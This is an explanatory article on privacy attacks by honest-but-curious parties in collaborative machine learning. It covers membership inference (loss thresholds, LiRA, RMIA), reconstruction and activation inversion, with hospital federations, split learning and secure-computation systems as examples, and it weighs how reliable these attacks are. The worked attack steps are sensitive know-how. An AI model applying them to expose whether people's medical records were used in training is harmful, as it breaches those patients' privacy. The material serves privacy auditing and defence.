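# Inferring training data and model details from shared weights and activations: attacks by honest-but-curious parties

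## What is shared, who sees it and what honest-but-curious means

Organisations often build or run a machine-learning model together while keeping some information private from one another. For example, hospitals may hold patient records, a company may hold the model, and a cloud provider may supply the computers. They share the model's parameters, the changes that training makes to those parameters, or the intermediate results of a calculation. Because these values depend on the private data, whoever receives them can try to infer that data. Cryptographers call a party honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, if it follows the agreed procedure but also studies whatever it receives along the way. Such a party can run its attacks on its own machines without breaking the procedure, so the other parties have little chance of noticing.

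The Cancer AI Alliance is one such arrangement. Four American cancer centres (Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins) founded it to train models on clinical records from all four without moving the records. Fred Hutch (2026) describes a pilot project to predict which patients with cancer in their bones should have early radiation. Clemens Grassberger, who is building the model, uses Fred Hutch's data to settle its structure, then sends it to the other centres. Each centre trains it on roughly 70% of its de-identified records, behind its own firewall, and sends back the result. A central component merges these results and returns an updated model, which the centres test on the remaining 30%. The cycle may repeat many times. According to Fred Hutch's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025), the shared adjustments number in the millions, and every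 centre gets a copy of the merged model.

In federated learning, participants, or clients, train a model jointly by sending updates to a server while keeping their own data. Fred Hutch says that this fosters collaboration "without compromising patient privacy", but *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists data-privacy risks among the method's trade-offs. The records stay with the clients, but how much the updates reveal about those records is an open question.

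To see why they might give away anything, suppose that the bone model is a neural network. Its *weights* are the adjustable numbers that training sets. When a doctor enters a patient's record, the first layer of the network combines the record with its weights and passes a vector of results to the next layer, which does the same in turn. These vectors are the *activations*, also called hidden or internal states, and they differ from patient to patient. The last layer gives the *output*, here a risk of fracture. During training, a program compares the output with what happened to the patient and computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Training then takes a small step against the gradient:

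θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here θ is the weights, ℓ the loss, x the patient's record, y what happened to the patient and η the size of the step. A gradient from one patient depends on that patient's record, and the finished weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the steps. A client may send single gradients or the total change after many steps, and people call either one an update.

Some networks share only a small part of a model. The US National Cancer Institute's *Federated Learning* reports that the institute is funding four centres in 2026 to adapt MedGemma, Google's open medical model, to match patients with clinical trials. Google has already trained this base model on broad data. Each centre fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller local dataset, and stores the result in an adapter, a small set of added weights. The centres share only the adapters, which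 hold far fewer numbers than the full model but are the part trained on the hospitals' own records.

Besides the training records, a user may want to keep queries to a finished model private, and the model itself may be a trade secret. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, a 2021 survey, separates the owners of training data from the owners of inference data, who submit the queries, and notes that someone submitting queries could also be trying to steal the model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Citadel*, a system for joint training, add that a model's owner may want to hide the training method as well as the architecture and weights, because the method is also valuable. It includes how the owner picks an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) or varies the step size over time.

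*Membership inference* attacks determine whether a given record was in the training set, which for a cancer model can reveal that somebody had cancer. *Extraction* makes a generative model output sequences from its training data, while *reconstruction* computes training examples from final weights or shared gradients without having the model generate them. *Activation inversion* recovers an input from the activations it produced. Attacks that target the model itself as property are called *model stealing* or *model extraction*.

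Activations can expose different people depending on whether they are shared during training or inference. In split learning, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model owner gives the data owners all layers up to a certain "cut layer" and keeps the rest. A data owner such as a hospital runs a record x through its layers and sends the model owner the activations h = f(x), where f stands for the hospital's layers. In split training, x is a training example. The hospital sends activations for it on every pass through the dataset and receives gradients back. In split inference, the model is already trained, and x is whatever a user types or uploads. A company that hosts the upper layers of a finished chatbot and can invert h can therefore read its users' messages, but it can learn about the training set only from the weights it holds.

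### The party that follows the rules

Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, give the usual definition of a semi-honest, or honest-but-curious, adversary. The parties under its control follow the protocol correctly, but it obtains their internal state, including every message they received, and uses it to look for information that should remain private. They consider this a rather weak model of an attacker. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, calls it "very weak" because it doesn't cover even a party that merely chooses its random numbers in a non-random way, and some natural protocols are no longer secure after a departure that small. Lindell says that security against semi-honest parties does prevent inadvertent leakage, so it suits parties who essentially trust each other and want to be sure that no record of their input turns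 up elsewhere.

Designers of machine-learning systems rely on the assumption anyway. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, a 2025 survey, finds it common in work on running transformers, the networks behind today's language models, on private inputs. The usual justification is reputation. In *AriaNN*, Ryffel, Tholoniat and colleagues (2020) consider a hospital working with an AI company and argue that a party caught breaking the protocol would face a major backlash. That is a fair reason to expect that the company won't tamper, but not that it won't analyze the numbers it is supposed to receive, since nobody would catch it doing so. It can also store those numbers and use a better attack on them years later.

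The AI company in this example is a *semi-trusted model owner*, meaning a party that legitimately holds all or part of a model and that the others trust to run the protocol but not to respect the privacy of their information. Zhang and colleagues describe the same kind of model owner. It follows the training procedure faithfully because it has no incentive to hinder it, but it may want the training data "for illicit use".

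### Four choices that fix a threat model

How dangerous an honest-but-curious party is depends on its role, what it sees, what else it knows and can compute, and whether it may deviate from the protocol or collude with others. A threat model has to specify these in addition to calling the party honest-but-curious.

A party's role determines which secrets are its own and which belong to others. A hospital in a federation, for example, supplies data and receives the model, so it has its own records to protect and could attack the records of others.

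The *view* is everything the party observes. Cryptographers list the party's own input, the random numbers it drew, and each message it received, in order. Machine-learning researchers tend to use coarser labels. A party with black-box access sees only outputs, one with gray-box access sees part of the internals, and one with white-box access sees all weights and activations. The exact list matters because a view can include revealing items that seem incidental. With the tool HE-MAN, for example, a client can get predictions on encrypted data without ever receiving the model. But Nocker, Drexel and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *HE-MAN* that, in one version, the encryption settings the client needs reveal the maximum number of multiplications in the model and the largest range of its intermediate values.

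Background knowledge covers whatever the party already has. Lindell and Pinkas model it as an "auxiliary input", and point out that an adversary may know part of another party's data, or know which values are unlikely. An attacker on a machine-learning model might hold a candidate record to test, or a public dataset that resembles the private one. The attacker can use such a dataset to train reference models, also called shadow models, and observe how members and non-members of a known training set score. Computing power also limits what an attacker can do. Cryptographic proofs mostly distinguish adversaries who must finish in polynomial time from adversaries without limits. For attacks on models, the practical limit is more often the computation needed for the reference models, each of which takes a training run.

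Honest-but-curious parties can collude, though the term seems to rule this out. Lindell and Pinkas list overlooking collusion among the common errors in the field and give an example in which several parties want the sum of their private numbers. The first party adds a large random number to its own and passes the total on. Each party in the chain adds its number, and at the end the first subtracts the random number and announces the sum. No party acting alone learns anything but the result. But if two parties share what they saw, they can subtract what the earlier one sent from what the later one received and get the sum of the numbers added between them. If there is only one party between them, they learn its exact number, even though both followed the protocol. A party that departs from the protocol, for instance by sending doctored weights, counts as malicious and can do more.

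Common ways of sharing a model reveal quite different information. In the table, *secure aggregation* means a protocol that gives a server the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update.

| Party | View | Access | Secrets of others within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated server | The shared model in every round and each client's update, or only the sum under secure aggregation | White-box | Clients' training records |
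| Federated client | The shared model in every round, besides its own data and updates | White-box | Other clients' training records |
| Host of some layers, split inference | The weights of its own layers and the activations that arrive for each query | Gray-box | Users' inputs; the other party's layers |
| Host of some layers, split training | The weights of its own layers, the activations of every training example and the gradients that cross the cut | Gray-box | Training examples and labels; the other party's layers |
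| Recipient of released weights | The final weights, with activations and outputs for any input it chooses to run, and nothing from the training itself | White-box | Training records |
| Safety auditor reading activations | Activations at chosen layers while the model serves users, sometimes with the weights | Gray-box or white-box | Users' inputs; the model's design |

The auditor is an unusual case because the purpose of sharing data with an auditor is to have it inspected. An auditor might run a small classifier over a model's activations to flag dangerous requests, and the operator might share activations instead of text to protect users' privacy. This works only if the auditor can't reconstruct the text from the activations.

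### What a semi-honest proof leaves open

A system that claims security against honest-but-curious parties often comes with a proof, and the proof has a precise meaning. Suppose two parties with inputs x and y want to compute a function f, from which the first party should receive f₁(x, y). The protocol is secure against a semi-honest first party if there is an efficient program S₁, the simulator, for which

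S₁(x, f₁(x, y)) ≈ view₁(x, y)

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart, except with negligible probability. The same must hold for the second party, and when f is randomized, the definition compares each side together with the outputs. The simulator gets only the party's own input and output. If that is enough to fake the party's entire view, then the party learned nothing more from the messages. CryptGPU, a system in which three servers compute jointly on data that none of them can read, uses a definition of this kind for both private training and private inference.

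The definition allows the party to have its output, f₁(x, y), so it does not limit what the party can infer from that output. Lindell and Pinkas write that secure computation does not address "whether the functionality should be computed in the first place". In their example, two people compute their average salary with a flawless protocol, and each can then work out the other's salary from the average and their own. Federated learning with two hospitals has the same problem. If the merged model is the plain average of their weights, hospital A can double it and subtract its own weights to get hospital B's, even if cryptography hid B's weights during the merge.

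More generally, if f is the training of a model and its output is the trained weights, the proof guarantees that a party learns nothing except what can be inferred from the weights, but it doesn't limit how much that is. Ryffel and colleagues acknowledge that in AriaNN, the data owner's privacy is at risk if the model owner gets the final model in plaintext. For encrypted predictions, the output is a stream of answers, and Nocker and colleagues place model inversion (inferring private data from a model's behaviour) and model extraction outside the scope of their work on this setting. Such exclusions are normal, and the 2020 survey *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms* observes that most designs in the field assume that whoever consumes the data and the model can be trusted.

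Citadel trains models inside enclaves, regions of memory that an Intel processor seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The data owners' records go into training enclaves, and the data owners may inspect the code that touches their records. The model owner's code runs in a separate enclave, which the data owners cannot inspect. Random masks hide the individual updates sent to that enclave and cancel out when the updates are summed. Zhang and colleagues assume that all these parties are honest but curious and that data owners may collude to obtain the model. Even with these protections, they say, Citadel does not prevent membership inference or data extraction by the model owner, who normally has the complete model in the clear once training ends (white-box access). They mention that the finished model could be sent straight into another enclave so that its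 owner never sees the weights, but they propose this as a defence against an owner who has deliberately built the model to retain its inputs.

The Citadel paper makes no error here and is open about its scope, but a hospital that read only the words "strong privacy guarantees" in the abstract would misjudge how well its data is protected. Three of Citadel's designers later worked on a successor, described in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024). That paper states that the original remained vulnerable to the privacy attacks known from federated learning. The successor adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what is released, and no longer assumes that the model owner's code is honest.

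PRICURE draws the lines elsewhere. It serves several model owners, say hospitals, each with a model trained on its own records, and a client who wants their combined prediction on a private input. Jarin and Eshete (2021), in *PRICURE*, assign the roles as follows:

- The model owners are semi-honest and keep their models and training data from each other.
- The client is semi-honest as well. It never sees any weights, but it may use the predictions to attempt membership inference, model extraction or model inversion.
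- The workers, servers that do the calculation, are honest-but-curious and do not collude. Each holds one share of every model and of the input. A share looks random by itself, and all the shares together add up to the secret.
- The aggregator, which puts the workers' partial results together, is fully trusted.

PRICURE treats the output as a privacy risk, which Citadel does not address. The aggregator adds random noise to each prediction before the client receives it. In a test on intensive care records, this lowered the accuracy of a membership inference attack by up to 9.02%. The design still depends on trusting the workers and the aggregator. Two workers that together hold all the shares can combine them to rebuild the models and the client's input. The aggregator sees the true predictions before it adds the noise, and the design relies solely on the assumption that it will not misuse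 them. A useful first step in comparing two "semi-honest" systems is to identify the party that each declares trusted.

### During training and after release

A federated server and a stranger who downloads the finished model both receive information that depends on the training records, but they receive different information at different times. Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues (2026) measured both risks in *FPLIER*, a method that lets several institutions jointly analyse gene expression, the activity levels of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. FPLIER is a matrix factorisation, which is much simpler than a neural network, so the leak is unusually easy to follow.

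The training data form a matrix Y with one row for each of p genes and one column for each of n samples. The method approximates Y as ZB, where Z is a smaller set of underlying patterns and B describes the individual samples. The institutions share Z, and each keeps its own part of B. The computation starts from the matrix YYᵀ, which records how the genes vary together. The server obtains YYᵀ as a sum over all institutions through secure aggregation, so it never sees any one institution's contribution.

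The server needs only the sum, YYᵀ, to test whether a candidate profile y was in the training data. From YYᵀ it can compute the directions in which the training samples vary, which span a space containing every training sample. It then projects y onto that space and measures the remainder, which is almost zero for a training sample. If there are fewer samples than genes, the samples span only part of the space of possible profiles, so anyone else's profile usually leaves a larger remainder. The test fails once the samples span the whole space, because every candidate then fits.

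Experiments by Malpetti and colleagues show this switch. They measured the attack's success by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They simulated a consortium of three kidney cancer cohorts, with 927 training samples in total and 18,113 genes, and the server's attack scored close to 1. Adding more than nine thousand public samples did not stop the attack, because there were still only 0.56 samples per gene. When the consortium kept only the 2,000 most variable genes, samples outnumbered genes after it had added 15% of the public data, and the attack's AUROC fell rapidly towards 0.5 at about that point.

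An attacker who has only the released model never sees YYᵀ. This attacker uses Z and one other parameter to compress and rebuild a candidate profile, then checks how well the rebuilt version correlates with the original. The correlation tends to be slightly higher for training samples. The attack was generally weaker than the server's when samples were scarce, and it also weakened as samples were added, but more gradually and less evenly. In a second simulated consortium of four institutions, it worked about equally well on two of them regardless of how much public data was added, and the same thing happened when the researchers divided the data differently. They suspect that the model's patterns happen to fit those two institutions' samples more closely, but say this needs further analysis.

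Malpetti and colleagues nevertheless regard the attack after release as more worrying, because anyone who holds the model can carry it out. Only the server can attack during training, and a consortium can choose its server. Their calculations also show that the result depends heavily on what else the server knows. If some institutions collude with the server, it can subtract their contributions from YYᵀ, and the remainder may again contain too few samples to hide anyone. The server could also subtract the contributions of the public samples if it knew exactly which ones were used in training, so each institution keeps its selection secret.

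Before release, each institution can run the second attack on its own records and, if the result is worrying, ask the consortium to withhold the model. This check is sensible and takes little effort, but it tests only one attack, and FPLIER offers no formal guarantee against a better one.

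## Membership inference from a model's loss, and how reliable it is

FPLIER's server could test for membership with a projection because a matrix factorisation is simple enough to work backwards from. Neural networks are too complex for this, so attacks on them usually start from the loss. To compute the loss on a candidate record, an attacker needs the record, its correct answer and the model's confidence in that answer. Every client in a federation can compute this confidence from the shared weights, and outsiders can often get it by querying the model.

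Researchers define membership inference as a game. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give the version that most later work follows:

1. A challenger draws a training set D from some distribution of records and trains a model f on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads it picks a record (x, y) from D, and on tails it draws a fresh record that is not in D.
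3. The adversary receives the record x with its correct answer y. It may query f and draw more records from the same distribution.
4. The adversary guesses how the coin fell, and wins if it is right.

The adversary normally computes a score for the record and guesses "member" if the score exceeds a threshold. A strict threshold gives a low false-positive rate (FPR, the share of non-members wrongly flagged) and usually a low true-positive rate (TPR, the share of members correctly flagged). A looser threshold raises both. The AUROC from the FPLIER experiments, which most papers on this attack call AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds.

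The adversary in this game already has the whole record, so it can learn only one bit, which is whether the record was in the training data. The coin is fair, so half of all candidates are members, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. Members and non-members come from the same distribution, so the adversary has to use the model to tell them apart. Experiments that break this last rule have produced some misleadingly high scores.

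### One threshold for every record

Yeom and colleagues proposed the simplest attack in 2018. The attacker guesses that a record is a member if its loss is below the average loss on the training set. The loss on a record is −log p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct answer. Training lowers the loss on members, so their loss is lower on average than that of non-members.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the classifier on 25,000 photographs and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The classifier reached 92% accuracy on new images. The attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time overall, but among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be surest, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the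 attack found no members.

Loss alone is an imperfect sign of membership because records differ in difficulty. A clear photograph of a ship gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while an odd photograph may keep a fairly high loss even after training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes this weakness in most attacks that don't account for difficulty. These attacks can identify non-members with confidence, but they confuse easy non-members with hard members.

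Accuracy and AUC hide this failure, and Carlini and colleagues argue that they are the wrong measures for privacy. Suppose that attack A determines membership with certainty for a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only attack A is useful in practice. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and this has become standard.

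Membership inference comes from genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that published summary statistics could reveal whether a particular person's genome was in a database. Shokri and colleagues brought it to neural networks in 2017, a year before Yeom's work, using a more laborious method. They trained several reference models on data similar to the target's and labelled each output "in" or "out", depending on whether the record was in that model's training set. They then trained a second set of models, one for each class of record, to recognise the difference, and applied those to the target's outputs. This replaces a hand-picked threshold with a learned rule, but the rule still treats all records of a class alike.

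### A threshold for each record

Setting the threshold separately for each record greatly improves the attack, as Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, point out. The best-known method for doing so is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, by Carlini and colleagues. To test a record x, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with x in the training set and half without it.
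2. Record each reference model's confidence p in the correct answer for x, and convert it to φ = log(p/(1−p)). Confidences on easy records bunch up just below 1, and the conversion spreads them into something close to a bell curve.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the values from the "in" models, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the values from the "out" models.
4. Compute φ for the target model and take the ratio of the two densities at that point.

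Λ(x) = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

A large Λ means that the target behaves like models that trained on x.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital's model has a confidence of 0.98 in the correct diagnosis for two patients, one with unusual symptoms and one textbook case. The loss is about 0.02 for both, so a single loss threshold cannot separate them, and φ is log(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.89 for both. For the unusual patient, the "in" models average 4.0 and the "out" models 1.0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The target's 3.89 is close to the first average and nearly three standard deviations above the second. The likelihood ratio is about 65, strong evidence that the hospital trained on this patient. For the textbook case, the averages are 4.2 and 4.0, because a model diagnoses this patient correctly whether or not it trained on them. With the same standard deviations,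 the ratio is 0.96 and the attacker learns almost nothing.

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test has a higher TPR at a given FPR than one that puts a threshold on that ratio. The optimal test would compare the probability of the entire trained model under the two hypotheses, but nobody can calculate this, so LiRA uses only the model's behaviour on x. It also assumes a Gaussian shape, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* notes that the test may fall short of the optimum where this assumption doesn't hold. Even so, LiRA identified about ten times as many CIFAR-10 members at low FPRs as earlier attacks did.

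The drawback is that the attack needs many reference models, up to 256 in the original experiments. An attacker with a fixed list of candidates can use the same reference models for all of them by training each model on a random half of the list, so that every candidate is "in" for half of the models. A candidate added later is "out" for all of them. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls an attacker adaptive if it can train new reference models after seeing the candidates and non-adaptive if it cannot. Other papers call these settings online and offline. A non-adaptive version of LiRA uses only "out" models and measures how unusual the target's φ would be for a non-member. It takes less compute but is considerably weaker.

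Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, set out to make do with one or two reference models. Estimating two averages and two spreads for each record takes many models. Their attack, RMIA, needs only the average confidence p̄(x) of the reference models on each record, and gets the rest of its information from other records z in the population, which cost queries and no training:

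r(x) = p(x) / p̄(x)

score(x) = share of records z for which r(x) / r(z) ≥ γ

Here p is the target's confidence and γ is a number of at least 1 that the attacker picks. If the reference models average 0.70 on the unusual patient, then r is 0.98/0.70 = 1.4. For the textbook case they might average 0.97, which gives an r of 1.01. The comparison with z measures how high 1.4 is relative to the r of people who were not in the training set. If 998 of 1,000 such people have an r of 1.4 or less, the score with γ = 1 is 0.998. At this setting the expected FPR is one minus the threshold, so an attacker who wants an FPR of 0.1% can set the threshold at 0.999 without knowing any true members.

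Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared RMIA and LiRA on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using one reference model that had not trained on the candidates. RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's, and RMIA identified about ten times as many members at a false positive rate of zero.

### Language models and the problem of dates

For a large language model, even one reference model requires a second pre-training run, which hardly any attacker can afford. Most attacks on these models therefore use only the target model. Wu and Cao (2025) survey them in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*. One attack flags a text as training data if the model predicts its tokens (words or pieces of words) well on average. Another, Min-K% Prob, uses only the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, on the theory that a text outside the training data contains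 a few tokens that the model predicts very poorly.

Several papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for attacks of this type. The researchers mostly didn't know what was in the training sets, so they treated texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. This breaks the rule that members and non-members come from the same distribution, because newer texts mention different events, people and products. A test that merely recognises recent writing would score well in such an experiment, even if the model revealed nothing about which texts it had trained on. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks often barely beat guessing when researchers follow the rule.

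Language models may reveal little about membership, or attacks without reference models may just be too weak to detect it. Hayes and colleagues ran experiments that could settle this. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a large collection of web text. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of texts and trained every model on a random half of it, so members and non-members differed only by chance. Their training sets held up to 50 million texts, while earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000.

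They attacked each target using LiRA with 128 reference models. Doubling that number raised the AUC by only 0.2%. They had also considered RMIA, which did better than LiRA with 4 to 16 reference models (with four, its AUC was 0.643 and LiRA's was 0.594). LiRA did better with more than 16, and also with one or two, where RMIA should have done better.

They first trained as developers commonly do, with 20 tokens of text for each parameter and a single pass, or epoch, over the data. LiRA's AUC for each size of model was:

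| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

The attack beats guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reaches 0.7 and rises and falls with no clear pattern as the models grow. Hayes and colleagues expected a roughly flat line because the amount of training data grew in proportion to model size. They suggest that small differences between training runs and the rule for choosing the amount of data may be partly responsible. When they trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, the TPR rose steadily with size. Extrapolating from the table to models hundreds of times larger would be unwise.

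Repeating the training data had a clearer effect. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, which is the same total amount of text. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. This matters for hospitals that fine-tune a shared model, because fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset. However, the second pass brought no significant gain in TPR at low FPRs, and in some cases the TPR fell, so the attacker's most confident guesses did not improve.

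Hayes and colleagues also found that texts used late in training were more exposed than those used early, and that the exposed texts were often longer. For many texts, though, the attack's result was close to random and could change if the researchers changed the random seed, which sets the order of the data.

In their last experiment, Hayes and colleagues compared membership inference with extraction. They took the 1,000 texts to which LiRA gave the highest scores for the 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were members, where random picks would have given about 500. They then measured how likely the model was to continue each text correctly for 50 tokens when given the first 50. None of the 713 was extractable in practice. Even for the easiest, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between the two attacks, which researchers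 had often treated as signs of the same memorisation. Training on a text can slightly change how a model behaves on it and still leave the model very unlikely to reproduce it.

### LiRA without the attacker's advantages

Most evidence for LiRA's strength comes from image classifiers, under conditions that help the attacker. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) removed those conditions in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of traffic-sign images and a set of shopping records. For each setting, they trained 256 models and attacked each one using the other 255 as reference models.

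Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues first examined how the owner trains the model. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained as in the original LiRA experiments, was 99.9% accurate on its training images and 93.6% accurate on new ones, but its average loss was 71 times higher on the new images. It was far more confident about images it had trained on, and LiRA detects that confidence. They then applied ordinary methods against overfitting: more varied distortions of the training images, randomly switching off part of the network during training, and a stronger penalty on large weights. The ratio of losses fell to 1.9, and accuracy on new images rose slightly, to 94.1%. LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% dropped from 10.3% to 2.7%. Fine-tuning a model that had already trained on a large image collection reduced the TPR to 0.5%, with an accuracy of 97%.

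This result runs counter to the worry about fine-tuning raised by Hayes and colleagues' repetition experiments. The fine-tuned image models made five passes over their data and still leaked less than models trained from scratch. Perhaps a model with a good starting point has less to memorise. Neither paper tests language models that start from a trained base, so the question remains open for the hospital adapters.

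The attacker must also choose a threshold for the ratio, above which it classifies an example as a member. Researchers usually pick the threshold that gives the desired FPR on the target's own members and non-members, but this requires the membership information that the attacker is trying to infer. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues instead used the median of the thresholds that gave the desired FPR on the reference models. This made little difference on the overfitted CIFAR-10 model. On the better-trained one, an intended FPR of 0.001% became 0.033% on average and varied enormously between targets. An attacker would not know how close the FPR on its own target was to the intended one.

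Even a correctly calibrated threshold doesn't show how far to trust a positive result. That depends on the prior π, the share of members among the candidates:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR)

The same attack on the same model is less reliable when fewer of the candidates are members. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1%, and there are 10,000 candidates. If half are members, the attacker correctly flags 500 of the 5,000 members and wrongly flags 5 of the 5,000 non-members, so a positive is right 99% of the time. If 1% are members, the attacker flags 10 of the 100 members and about 10 of the 9,900 non-members, so a positive is right about half the time. LiRA's ratio multiplies the attacker's prior odds, so the resulting probability also depends on the share of members. The unusual patient's ratio of 65 gives a probability of over 98% if the prior odds are even, but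 only about 40% if one candidate in a hundred is a member.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues measured almost exactly these values on the overfitted CIFAR-10 model, and much lower precision on the others. The table gives their results for an intended FPR of 0.1%, with thresholds from the reference models. Each value is an average over 256 targets, so the columns don't fit the formula exactly.

| CIFAR-10 model | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
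|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 10.2% | 0.10% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| With methods against overfitting | 2.8% | 0.19% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with the same methods | 0.6% | 0.11% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

The prior probability that a person's record was used in training depends on who is attacking. In the Cancer AI Alliance's pilot, each centre trains on about 70% of its records, so someone who knows that a person's record was eligible starts from a prior of about 70%. That attacker already knows the person is a cancer patient. An insurer who tests names from the general population would learn this from a true positive, but starts from a prior far below 1%.

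Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds. At an intended false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 images as members in at least one run, but only 367 of them (7.6%) in all 12. At 0.1%, the share flagged in every run was 15.2%. The ranking of images by vulnerability was more consistent, with an average rank correlation of about 0.83 between runs, and most images that dropped out of the top group fell just below the cutoff. They conclude that LiRA is better at ranking records by risk than at identifying a small, fixed set of vulnerable ones.

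Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues acknowledge that this instability is only partly reassuring, because organisations usually release one particular model. A record that this model exposes stays exposed even if retraining would have hidden it.

### Weak threat or worst case

Three of the four, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), go further in a second paper, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*. They argue that these attacks are weak threats to privacy under realistic conditions, and that defending against them with methods that reduce accuracy is often unjustified. They count an attack as serious only if it works on a model that is not overfitted and is close to the best available for its task, achieves at least 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members, and is within an attacker's resources. They then check 13 attacks against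 these criteria, across 61 combinations of attack and dataset.

No combination meets all of these requirements, and only 16 of the 61 were precise enough. Where the papers gave enough information, 27 of 37 target models were more than ten percentage points less accurate on new data than on training data, and only 12 of 50 came within 5% of the best known accuracy. In one of Shokri and colleagues' experiments, on CIFAR-100, the target classified 20% of new images correctly, while the best models now reach 96%.

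These counts reflect how researchers have tested attacks more than what the attacks can do. The review records a failure when nobody has tried an attack on a competitive model, even though the attack might have worked. The LiRA re-evaluation is better evidence because it ran the missing experiments, and it supports the review's position for image classifiers. The review's requirement on computation is also debatable. It rates any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, which counts against both RMIA and LiRA. Yet Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained their 256 CIFAR-10 models in about 29 hours. A hospital or company that already takes part in training the target has the equipment, knows the architecture and settings, and holds similar records. The computation needed is a real obstacle for anyone attacking a large language model, but a minor one for a federation's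 client attacking a small classifier.

The review also argues, without relying on experiments, that people can plausibly deny whatever an attacker infers about them. If the training set covers a whole population, everyone is a member and there is nothing to infer. If it covers only part, the attacker can't be certain of a person's confidential details, because someone else outside the training set may match everything the attacker knows about that person.

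This argument works well for coarse records such as age, sex and postcode, but less well for a gene-expression profile with thousands of values, which nobody else is likely to share. If every training record comes from a cancer patient, membership alone reveals the diagnosis, and the review counts this as a possible violation of privacy. The review would call it implausible that an attacker already has such a detailed profile. That is fair for a stranger, but not for a laboratory or another hospital that once treated the same patient. The argument also requires the attacker to be certain, yet an insurer or an employer could harm somebody based on a 70% probability. The review accepts that uncertain results may still give an attacker leads.

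People who audit models for leaks want to know the risk to the most exposed person, which an average over everyone can hide. Carlini and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if it reliably identifies even a few people in a sensitive dataset. An auditor who works for the model's owner knows the true members, can set thresholds on the target model itself and may choose a pool in which half the candidates are members. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues removed these conditions, but the auditor has good reason to use them, because the aim is to find out how much a very well-informed attacker could learn. Du and colleagues note that others recommend adaptive attacks for auditing for the same reason.

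From this point of view, LiRA may understate the risk. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, ran LiRA and two other attacks on CIFAR-10 at the same FPR and found that the attacks flagged largely different members. The flagged sets also changed when they reran a single attack with new random seeds. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues take such disagreement as a sign that individual results are unreliable. For auditors, Wang and colleagues instead conclude that a record one attack misses may still be exposed to another. By combining attacks and repeated runs, they raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% to five times that of the best single attack. Attacks also keep improving. Du and colleagues take the records that an attack scores as most likely to be members, train new reference models on data that includes them, and use those models to judge the remaining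 candidates. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this raised LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.001% more than fivefold.

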